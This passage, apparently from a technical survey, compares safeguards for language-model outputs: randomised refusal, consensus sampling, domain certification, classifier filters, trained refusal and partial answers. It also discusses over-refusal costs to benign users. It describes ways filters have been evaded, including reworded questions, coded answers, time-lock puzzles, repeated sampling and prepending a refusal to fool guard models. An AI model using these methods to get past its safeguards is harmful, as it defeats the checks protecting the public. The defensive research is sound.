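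Even for copyright, the guarantee has gaps. Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that a near access-free model can still let users copy works word for word. A user can either ask many questions, each of which recovers a few bits, or write a single prompt that contains a work's ideas but none of its wording.

One prompt could be enough if one model responds to it by reciting the work and the other by writing random characters. The only text that both could produce is the work. The lower of the two probabilities they assign to it is minute, but rescaling raises it to 1, so the combined model always recites the work. This doesn't violate the definition, because b is enormous for that prompt. Consensus sampling would almost always abstain here, because Z would be close to zero. The example is a strong argument for letting such methods abstain.

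*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) is a more practical successor that adjusts the text as the model writes it instead of rejecting finished drafts. It pairs a capable model with a small one trained only on openly licensed text. For each token, it mixes the two models' probabilities, staying as close to the capable model as possible within a budget that limits how far the mixture may diverge from the small model. Any unused budget carries over to later tokens. The starting budget is smaller when the prompt looks like the opening of a memorised book.

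Across six pairs of models, this removed up to 75% of the difference in copying between the capable model and the small one, with nearly the same fluency and accuracy as before. For a 70-billion-parameter model, it took only 1.1 times as long. But the main guarantee limits an average divergence, so a particular output can exceed it. That may be tolerable for a long copied passage, but the same weakness makes an average leakage limit unsuitable when even one success is too many.

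### Staying on topic

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, use a similar test to keep a specialised chatbot on its subject. Their method, VALID, compares the main model with a much smaller guide model trained only on texts about that subject. The guide never receives the user's prompt, so the prompt's wording cannot change the probability the guide assigns to a draft.

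Let N be the number of tokens in a draft y, L(y | x) the probability that the main model gives it after prompt x, and G(y) the guide's probability. The service accepts the draft if:

log2 [ L(y | x) / G(y) ] ≤ b × N

Otherwise it tries again, up to T times, and then abstains. Emde and colleagues prove that for every possible prompt:

chance of releasing y ≤ 2^(bN) × T × G(y)

The proof has two cases. If y fails the test, the service never releases it. If y passes, the main model's probability of writing it is at most 2^(bN) × G(y), and T attempts multiply that probability by at most T.

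Suppose an off-topic sentence has ten tokens, with b = 2 and T = 1. If the guide gives each token a probability of 0.01, then G(y) is 10^−20 and the bound is about 10^−14. An attacker may find a prompt that makes the main model nearly certain to write this sentence, but the high L(y | x) then makes the draft fail, because the sentence can pass only when the main model was very unlikely to write it.

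Emde and colleagues measured the cost on a medical question-answering system built from Llama 3 8B and a guide with 184 million parameters. The off-topic answers came from a general reading test:

| Bound on every off-topic answer in the test set | Score on medical questions |
|---|---|
| None | 73.4% |
| 10^−5 | 66.7% |
| 10^−10 | 47.7% |

At 10^−5, the service wrongly rejected 15% of on-topic answers, a much smaller share than the 95.6% that benign users lose under randomised refusal at t = 0.044. But the protection is different, because the bound applies to each exact text separately. If there are 10^14 ways to word the same off-topic advice, and each has a bound of 10^−14, the bounds add up to 1 and place no limit on the probability of giving that advice in some form. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that the total over all unwanted texts is intractable, so they report the worst case in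 a finite test set.

The guide also scores a draft without its context. "Once a year" is a sensible answer to a question about filing tax returns but a bad answer to one about showering, and a guide for a tax chatbot gives it the same probability in both cases. A small guide also cannot reliably distinguish a sentence from its opposite. VALID can stop a bank's chatbot from writing poetry, but a guide trained on fraud prevention would probably give a fairly high probability to advice on committing fraud.

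### Votes instead of probabilities

All the methods so far need the probability that a model gives to a complete draft, which many commercial services don't reveal. *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (Watts and Sokol, 2024) describes an early method that doesn't need this probability. Several copies of a checker model vote on each draft. If too many disapprove, the service generates a new draft and repeats the vote until one passes.

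Watts and Sokol gave GPT-3.5 a password to protect and attacked it with one prompt that revealed the password in 22% of sampled replies. With six checkers, the failure rate among approved replies fell to 3.2%. In the version published in September 2026, they added a test in which a user insists on a wrong answer to a mathematics problem. Voting reduced GPT-4o mini's error rate from 62% to 15.6%, at 6.6 times the cost of an unchecked reply. They write in that version that a draft needed four approvals out of six, but their predicted error rates fit only a threshold of three, which matches the 2024 rule of rejecting a draft at four disapprovals.

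Watts and Sokol prove that failures can fall exponentially as the operator does more checking, if the checkers approve some safe reply more often than any unsafe one. Nobody can confirm this for every possible reply, and an attacker will look for an exception. If the checkers approve one harmful reply more often than any other, more votes and a stricter threshold will select for it. Consensus sampling doesn't have this weakness as long as s of the models are safe, because it doesn't rely on any model's ability to recognise harm.

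### What each method needs and what it bounds

The methods differ most in what the operator has to know beforehand:

| Method | What the operator must know or have | What it bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised refusal | The most that one answer can leak | Average leakage about a harmful answer, per question |
| Consensus sampling | How many models are safe, and every model's probabilities | Chance of any harmful output, as a multiple of the safe models' risk |
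| Reliable Consensus Sampling | The same | The same, plus a term that is large when models disagree |
| Near access-freeness | Which training texts share copyrighted material | Chance of copying, as a multiple of a safe model's |
| Domain certification | A guide model trained only on the permitted subject | Chance of each exact text, for any prompt |
| Checker votes | How often checkers approve good and bad replies | Estimated failure rate on prompts like those tested |

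Neither randomised refusal nor consensus sampling can replace the other. Suppose a hostile model hides a 67-bit card number in every picture it draws. Randomised refusal at t = 0.044 would release 4.4% of those pictures with the number intact. Consensus sampling with R = 4 would release the number with a probability of at most 4 × 2^−67, if safe models would produce it only by chance. But if a swindler asks how people come to trust a stranger, every well-behaved model gives much the same helpful answer, so consensus sampling is unlikely to withhold it. Randomised refusal at the same t would withhold it 95.6% of the time.

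A service could run consensus sampling first and then toss the coin. The leakage limit would still hold if the operator counted abstentions among the possible answers when working out the worst case, as the repaired refusal rule requires. The coin would also multiply the chance of a harmful output by t. Benign users would lose the answers the coin withholds as well as those on which the models disagree.

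## How deployed filters and trained refusals compare

The safeguards that large AI companies describe in their own papers are mostly filters and trained refusals. Both are meant to withhold only harmful answers, so benign users lose far fewer answers than they would under random refusal. But neither limits what a user can learn from a harmful question that gets through.

### How a threshold filter works

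A filter scores a text and compares the score with a threshold. The score usually comes from a language model that developers have retrained to estimate how likely a text is to be harmful. An input filter scores the request before the main model answers, and an output filter scores the answer.

Suppose a service receives a million harmless requests and 1,000 harmful ones. With invented figures, its filter might perform like this at three thresholds:

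| Threshold | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50,000 (5%) | 20 (2%) |
| 0.5 | 5,000 (0.5%) | 100 (10%) |
| 0.9 | 500 (0.05%) | 300 (30%) |

A lower threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. Because harmless requests are much more common, they can make up most of what a filter blocks. At a threshold of 0.5, they account for 5,000 of the 5,900 blocked requests.

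A coin that stopped 90% of the harmful answers would refuse 900,000 of the harmless requests, while this filter refuses 5,000. However, every harmful request has the same 10% chance of an answer under the coin, whereas the filter lets the same 100 requests through every time. A user who finds one of them gets the whole answer, so the filter does not bound the worst case, however well it does on average.

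The two methods also differ in what the operator fixes first. An operator using randomised refusal fixes the leakage and accepts whatever usefulness remains. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, limited false refusals instead. They tried many pairs of input and output thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreak attempts within three limits. One limit allowed the filters to add at most 0.5 percentage points to refusals in longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They set no limit on how much harm could still get through.

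### Stopping an answer halfway

Chatbots show an answer while the model is still writing it, so a filter that waited for the end would delay every user. The output filter that Sharma and colleagues built scores the answer after each token, estimating from the text so far whether the complete answer will be harmful. When the score passes the threshold, the service stops the answer, but the user keeps what has already appeared.

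Suppose the scores after four successive sentences are 0.05, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. The user reads three sentences before the service stops if the threshold is 0.5, and two if it is 0.3. A blocked answer can therefore leak its opening. The stopping point also depends on the draft, so it can reveal information about the draft, just as the filter that blocked only "yes" did.

Software errors can make this worse. During the tests by Sharma and colleagues, the surrounding software mistakenly kept sending up to 128 tokens after the filter had flagged an answer, which made it seem that one participant had defeated the filters completely.

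Training such a filter is awkward because a harmful answer and a harmless one may begin with the same words. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening towards 0.5, although nothing in it is harmful yet. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Constitutional Classifiers++* by giving most weight in training to the places where the filter is most confident of harm. Training then barely penalises a low score on a harmless opening. They also average the scores over 16 tokens during training, so a single odd word is less likely to stop an answer.

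### Anthropic's 2025 filters

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic named their filters after a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the service permits and restricts. A language model wrote example requests and answers for each category. The researchers then made more examples by translating, paraphrasing and rewriting these in the style of known jailbreaks.

In a test of a prototype, outsiders could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one approach that extracts detailed answers to most questions in a field. The target was ten questions about weapons of mass destruction. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives.

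That prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, which is too much for any commercial service. Sharma and colleagues then built cheaper filters for a narrower constitution and ran automated tests on them. The guarded model blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds the researchers had left out of training, while the same model without filters blocked 14%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

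The human testers therefore spent their thousands of hours attacking a different system from the one with the 0.38% figure. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's broader constitution, the resulting system refused about 1.74% of traffic, and the human testers never had a chance to attack that version directly.

Participants with the highest-scoring reports either reworded a harmful question until it looked innocent or drew out very long answers that happened to cover many of the points on the marking scheme. Sharma and colleagues conclude that these participants mostly exploited the marking rather than getting around the filters. That is probably fair for the long answers. For the reworded questions, it depends on how much the answers taught, which leakage measures but a marking scheme does not.

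### The 2026 successor

The 2025 output filter read answers without the requests, so it could miss an answer whose meaning depended on the request. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair of filters with one that reads the whole exchange. This worked better but used 50% more compute, so they added a first filter that needs little compute and passes only suspicious exchanges to the second.

In the final version, the first filter is a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the thousands of internal numbers a language model computes for each token as it writes. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate filter. The probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to the larger filter. The final score then gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the larger filter a weight of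 0.45.

They tested four designs against paid attackers, with eight target questions. A high-risk attack is one that answers at least six of the eight with half the detail of an unguarded model:

| Design | Attempts | High-risk attacks found | Per million attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
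| One filter for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final version clearly needs less computing than the 2025 design. If the 2025 design adds roughly a quarter to the computing needed to run a model, as Sharma and colleagues' filters did, the final version adds less than 1%.

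The gain in robustness is less certain. At the old design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk attacks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time, so finding only one is weak evidence that the final version is harder to break. No paid attacker found a universal jailbreak for either two-stage design, but experts outside the bounty programme found some for the version without the probe, using automated tools and considerable effort.

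Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% rate from 2025. Their own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of requests, so most of the improvement came before the new ideas. The two intermediate designs refused even fewer. Still, 0.05% is one request in 2,000, and some of those requests were presumably harmful.

OpenAI reduces computation in much the same way. In an October 2025 report, it describes small, fast classifiers that select which content a slower reasoning model should examine. The slower model sometimes runs in the background so that users don't have to wait. A background check can end a conversation, but the user may already have read the answer.

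### Filters on the newest models

The average refusal rate is a poor measure of how often the filters block users in the fields they cover. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it said it had deliberately made the filters cautious and that harmless requests would sometimes trigger them. In the model's system card, a document on testing and safety published with a release, Anthropic describes the cybersecurity safeguards as very hard to break but not unbreakable.

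One technique got through, and the United States responded by imposing export controls on the model. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure applies to a known attack and can't be assumed to hold for new ones. Even for the known attack, if each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, a user would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts.

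In September 2026, Anthropic wrote in the card for Fable 5.1 that the model's greater skill in cybersecurity called for a wider safety margin. It said the model's filters would still block some benign and borderline work, though with fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch. The blogger paddo (2026) notes in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Anthropic measured the cybersecurity filters' effect on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. The filters lowered Fable 5.1's score on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, by 5.1 percentage points.

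Fable 5 passes many blocked requests to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing them. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on a test called Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the filters diverted to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. If the overall rate is a simple weighted average, the filters diverted about 15% of the tasks. A benign user whose request is diverted gets a somewhat worse answer, which is much better than an empty reply. An attacker gets an answer too, and paddo reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model.

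### Refusal phrases that mislead filters

Accidental patterns in a filter's training examples can become weaknesses in the filter. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) examines the data behind several open guard models, which are filters that anyone can download. One data set has 21,286 replies to harmful requests. The model refuses in 10,651 of them, and all of those are labelled "unharmful". The data therefore doesn't teach a guard that a reply can contain both a refusal and harmful content.

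Feng and colleagues took replies that people had labelled harmful, added a short refusal and left the rest unchanged. They then counted how often a guard changed its verdict from harmful to unharmful. These are the results with the refusal at the start of the reply:

| Guard | Harmful replies caught before the change | Verdicts changed by a refusal | Verdicts changed by an unrelated sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
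| WildGuard 7B | 67.4% | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 74.1% | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 75.5% | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 71.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Reasoning 4B | 64.9% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

All the percentages are shares of the same harmful replies, so WildGuard's detection rate fell from 67% to about 30%. The two Nemotron guards hardly reacted to refusals specifically. Their training data includes 5,200 extra safe replies that do more than refuse, such as by explaining a danger or suggesting an alternative. This fits the explanation, but the guards also differ in other ways.

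Feng and colleagues partly repaired the error, without retraining, by suppressing a small set of internal components linked to it. Across seven guards, the average share of changed verdicts fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, and the guards still recognised real refusals about as well as before. The researchers tested only open guards, so the figures don't carry over to Anthropic's or OpenAI's filters. But any laboratory that collects its harmless examples from a well-behaved model could make the same mistake, because such a model refuses most harmful requests.

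### Refusal inside the model

Trained refusal needs no separate filter. Developers train the model on examples of harmful requests paired with refusals, or reward it when it refuses such requests. This adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model. But trained refusal has no threshold to adjust afterwards, so a developer who wants the model to refuse more or less often usually has to train it again.

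Sharma and colleagues compared the layers on a sample of requests from their bounty programme. A model with no safety training gave a harmful answer to about 16% of them, and ordinary safety training reduced this only to 14%. Adding an input filter cut it to 2%, and adding both filters cut it to 0.5%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to training, because participants wrote these requests to get past filters and often softened the question to do so.

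Newer models refuse harmful requests more reliably. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also reports that Astra handles unsafe requests better while refusing fewer harmless ones, so greater caution alone doesn't explain the improvement.

Trained refusal can also be largely lost between versions. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside test of several versions of OpenAI's next model. With its filters switched off, an early version rarely refused one set of harmful requests, unlike earlier models tested without filters. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the set. The versions with all their safeguards had also refused every request, so ordinary users would not have noticed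 the problem. This supports using both layers and testing each with the other switched off.

### Refusals that vary by accident

Language models pick their words partly at random. The random choices start from a number called the seed, and a setting called the temperature controls how often the model picks less likely words. A model can therefore refuse a request once and answer the same request the next time.

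In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) measured how often a model's replies to the same harmful request vary between refusal, partial answer and full answer. The study used 876 requests and four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received every request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, and another model labelled the replies. Depending on the model, replies to 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label.

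At the highest temperature, changing only the seed changed the label for 13% to 24% of requests. At a temperature of zero, where the model always picks the most likely word, the figure was still 5% to 12%. Part of this variation is labelling noise, since the judge model sometimes gave different labels when nothing important had changed. Two judge models agreed on 89% of labels.

Trained refusal is thus already partly random, but nobody chose the probabilities. In 20 attempts at different temperatures, one request for a copyrighted passage drew ten refusals, seven partial answers and three full answers. The release probability for a full answer was therefore about 0.15, averaged over those temperatures. If the attempts were independent, a user who asked ten times would have about an 80% chance of getting at least one full answer.

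The odds also depend on the subject. Of 112 requests about copyright, 89% were unstable, which Larsen defines as fewer than 16 of the 20 replies getting the same label, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm were. Unlike a fixed t, this chance of refusal comes from the model's processing of the request and may well depend on what it would have answered. A refusal can therefore be informative, and no leakage limit follows. Lowering the temperature makes both the refusals and the failures more consistent.

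Larsen tested small models, and larger ones may be more consistent, but the result still matters for interpreting any refusal rate measured by asking each question once. With all temperatures pooled, a single reply from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority label only 92.5% of the time.

### Partial answers

With GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI introduced a different kind of training that it calls safe completions. Earlier training taught the model to judge the user's intent and then either comply fully or refuse. Safe-completion training instead scores each answer for helpfulness and for safety and multiplies the two scores to get the reward.

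Suppose a user asks how swindlers win the trust of elderly people. A detailed script might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so the reward is 0. A flat refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation with advice on spotting the signs might score 0.7 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.7. The model learns to write the general explanation without having to determine whether the user is a care worker or a thief.

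Safe completions suit dual-use questions much better than a yes-or-no verdict. They are still in use, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes separate tests of them for difficult requests, users under 18 and agents.

Randomised refusal makes leaks less frequent and could be combined with partial answers, which leak less information each time. In the earlier example, the malicious user's belief in the right answer starts at 10% and a full answer leaks 2.25 nats. If a general answer raises that belief only to 25%, it leaks 0.25 × ln 2.5, or 0.23 nats. With a limit of 0.1 nats, the release probability rises from 0.044 to 0.44, so benign users would get a general answer nearly half the time instead of a full one about once in 22 questions.

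Safe-completion training makes revealing answers rarer but does not rule them out. If a jailbreak can still extract the full answer, the worst case remains 2.25 nats, and at t = 0.44 the jailbreaking user can expect to learn almost one nat. An inferential adversary may also learn enough by combining several general answers.

### Looser rules for known users

A provider that knows who its users are can refuse fewer requests. Anthropic sells the same underlying model under two names. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Mythos 5.2 differs from Fable 5.2 only in having more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI planned to open Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities first to a group of testers and then, through a programme called Daybreak Blue, to more people doing defensive work. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which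 covers a model for scientific research, also lists trust-based access among its safeguards.

Verified access goes to the people whom filters inconvenience most, and it would fit easily into randomised refusal. The service could set t at 1 for verified professionals and 0.044 for everyone else. Users know whether they have passed the check, so they would learn nothing about the answer from the difference in t.

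For a malicious user, the identity check then works like the coin toss. If it wrongly admits 4.4% of malicious applicants and an answer leaks 2.25 nats, their expected leakage from one question is again 0.1 nats, and real professionals lose no answers. But a malicious user who passes the check can ask about everything, whereas winning a coin toss gets them only one answer. A stolen professional account gives the same access. The check can also exclude a trainee or a carer who works alone, with no employer to vouch for them, who may have a good reason to ask but no way to prove it.

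### What filters cannot guarantee

*Position* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), the paper that preceded the refusal rule, distinguishes two ways to censor text. Syntactic censorship checks for patterns, such as particular words, which a program can detect reliably. Semantic censorship is an attempt to judge what the text means or does.

Glukhov and colleagues base their argument about programs on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no single procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given behaviour, unless all programs have it or none do. Acting as malware is a behaviour that only some programs have, so no filter can correctly sort all programs into malware and everything else. An overcautious filter could still catch all malware by blocking every program it can't verify, but it would also block some harmless programs. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem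 doesn't strictly apply to real computers, whose memory is finite.

Their theorem about ordinary text needs no infinite machines. It assumes that the model can rewrite its answer in any code the user specifies, that the user may know a code the filter doesn't, and that a coded harmful answer counts as harmful if the reader can decode it. The proof runs as follows:

1. Suppose some replies are permitted and others are forbidden.
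2. Choose equal numbers of each and pair them off. The pairing is a code that turns each of those forbidden replies into a permitted one.
3. When the filter sees one of the permitted replies, it can't tell whether the model meant it literally or wrote it in code.
4. Since the user may know the code, the filter must treat the reply as forbidden, which contradicts step 1.

The only consistent policies are therefore to permit everything or to forbid everything. The weak point is step 4, which treats a possibility as a fact. A practical filter would estimate how likely it is that a reply about tea is a coded message, and would usually let it through. The theorem also covers only filters that read the output alone. A filter that reads the whole exchange, like the one in Anthropic's 2026 system, may detect the user setting up the code. Glukhov and colleagues reply that interpreting such instructions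 can be as hard as predicting what a program will do.

They add that even a perfect judge of single replies can't stop users from combining permitted answers, the problem that monitoring across requests is meant to solve.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) use cryptography to prove a related result in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. For some language models, no efficient input filter can work, because an attacker can easily write harmful requests that the filter can't distinguish from harmless ones. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are messages that anyone can unlock, but only after a long computation that extra machines don't shorten. A model with enough computing time can unlock the message and act on it even when the filter has too little time to read it.

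The result depends on three assumptions. Time-lock puzzles must exist, which cryptographers believe but haven't proved. The filter must have less computing time than the model, as lightweight filters do. The model must also be able to open the puzzle and follow the hidden request, and the theorem establishes only that such models exist, not that any commercial model can do this. Ball, Gluch and colleagues prove a similar result for output filters in one setting, also under cryptographic assumptions. They conclude that filters without access to the model's internals can't guarantee safety. The probe that Cunningham and colleagues use reads the model's internal numbers, so this conclusion doesn't cover it, but nobody has proved that the probe would catch such a request.

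Randomised refusal isn't vulnerable to codes or locked messages. The random choice to release or withhold an answer doesn't depend on its text, so a coded answer is as likely to be released as a plain one, and coding an answer can't add information to it. The bound on leakage holds as long as the operator's worst case covers the most informative answer the model can give in any form.

### Raising the attacker's cost

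A filter that can be broken is still useful if breaking it takes more time, skill or money than most attackers will spend. By that standard, the filters tested by Cunningham and colleagues did well. Attackers found four universal jailbreaks for the 2025 design and reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. The only universal jailbreak for the whole-exchange filter took 100 hours. The only high-risk attack on the final design took 30 hours and was not universal.

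Evading a filter can also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues measured this on Claude Opus 4 with difficult science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. The difference between the attacks worries them because it suggests that a better attack could preserve more of the model's ability.

Sharma and colleagues give a simple model of how much imperfect protection helps when a harmful project has many steps. They suppose that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets only partial information. For ten independent steps, the chance of getting ten detailed answers is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. They call the model illustrative, and its weakness is the assumption that the steps are independent, since a universal jailbreak that works for one step will probably work for the next.

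An attacker who has spent 30 hours breaking a filter can reuse the method for every later question and share it with others until the company notices and repairs the filter, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Randomised refusal is no harder for a novice to beat than for an expert, but the attacker has to beat it again for each new answer. Filters are therefore better at deterring unskilled attackers, and randomised refusal is better at deterring skilled attackers who want many answers.

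The argument from cost is much weaker for an inferential adversary, whose harmless-looking questions may never set off the filter.

The table compares the safeguards as a service might use each of them alone:

| Safeguard | Guarantee | Against whom | What the operator must know | Cost to benign users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised refusal | Average leakage per question stays below ε | Anyone whose starting belief the worst case covers, however they word the question | The most that one answer can leak | 95.6% of answers at t = 0.044 |
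| Filter | None in the worst case, only a failure rate on tested attacks | People who want forbidden text and lack the time or skill to get around the filter | Which content to restrict, with examples of harmful and harmless text | About 0.05% of requests in Anthropic's 2026 system, but more in sensitive fields |
| Trained refusal | None, and the refusal rate can change with the seed, the temperature and the version | Mainly people who ask openly | Which requests the model should refuse | Some needless refusals, which vary from one attempt to the next |
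| Partial answers | None, though a typical answer should leak less | People who need exact details and can't piece them together | Which details make an answer dangerous | Missing detail on sensitive subjects |
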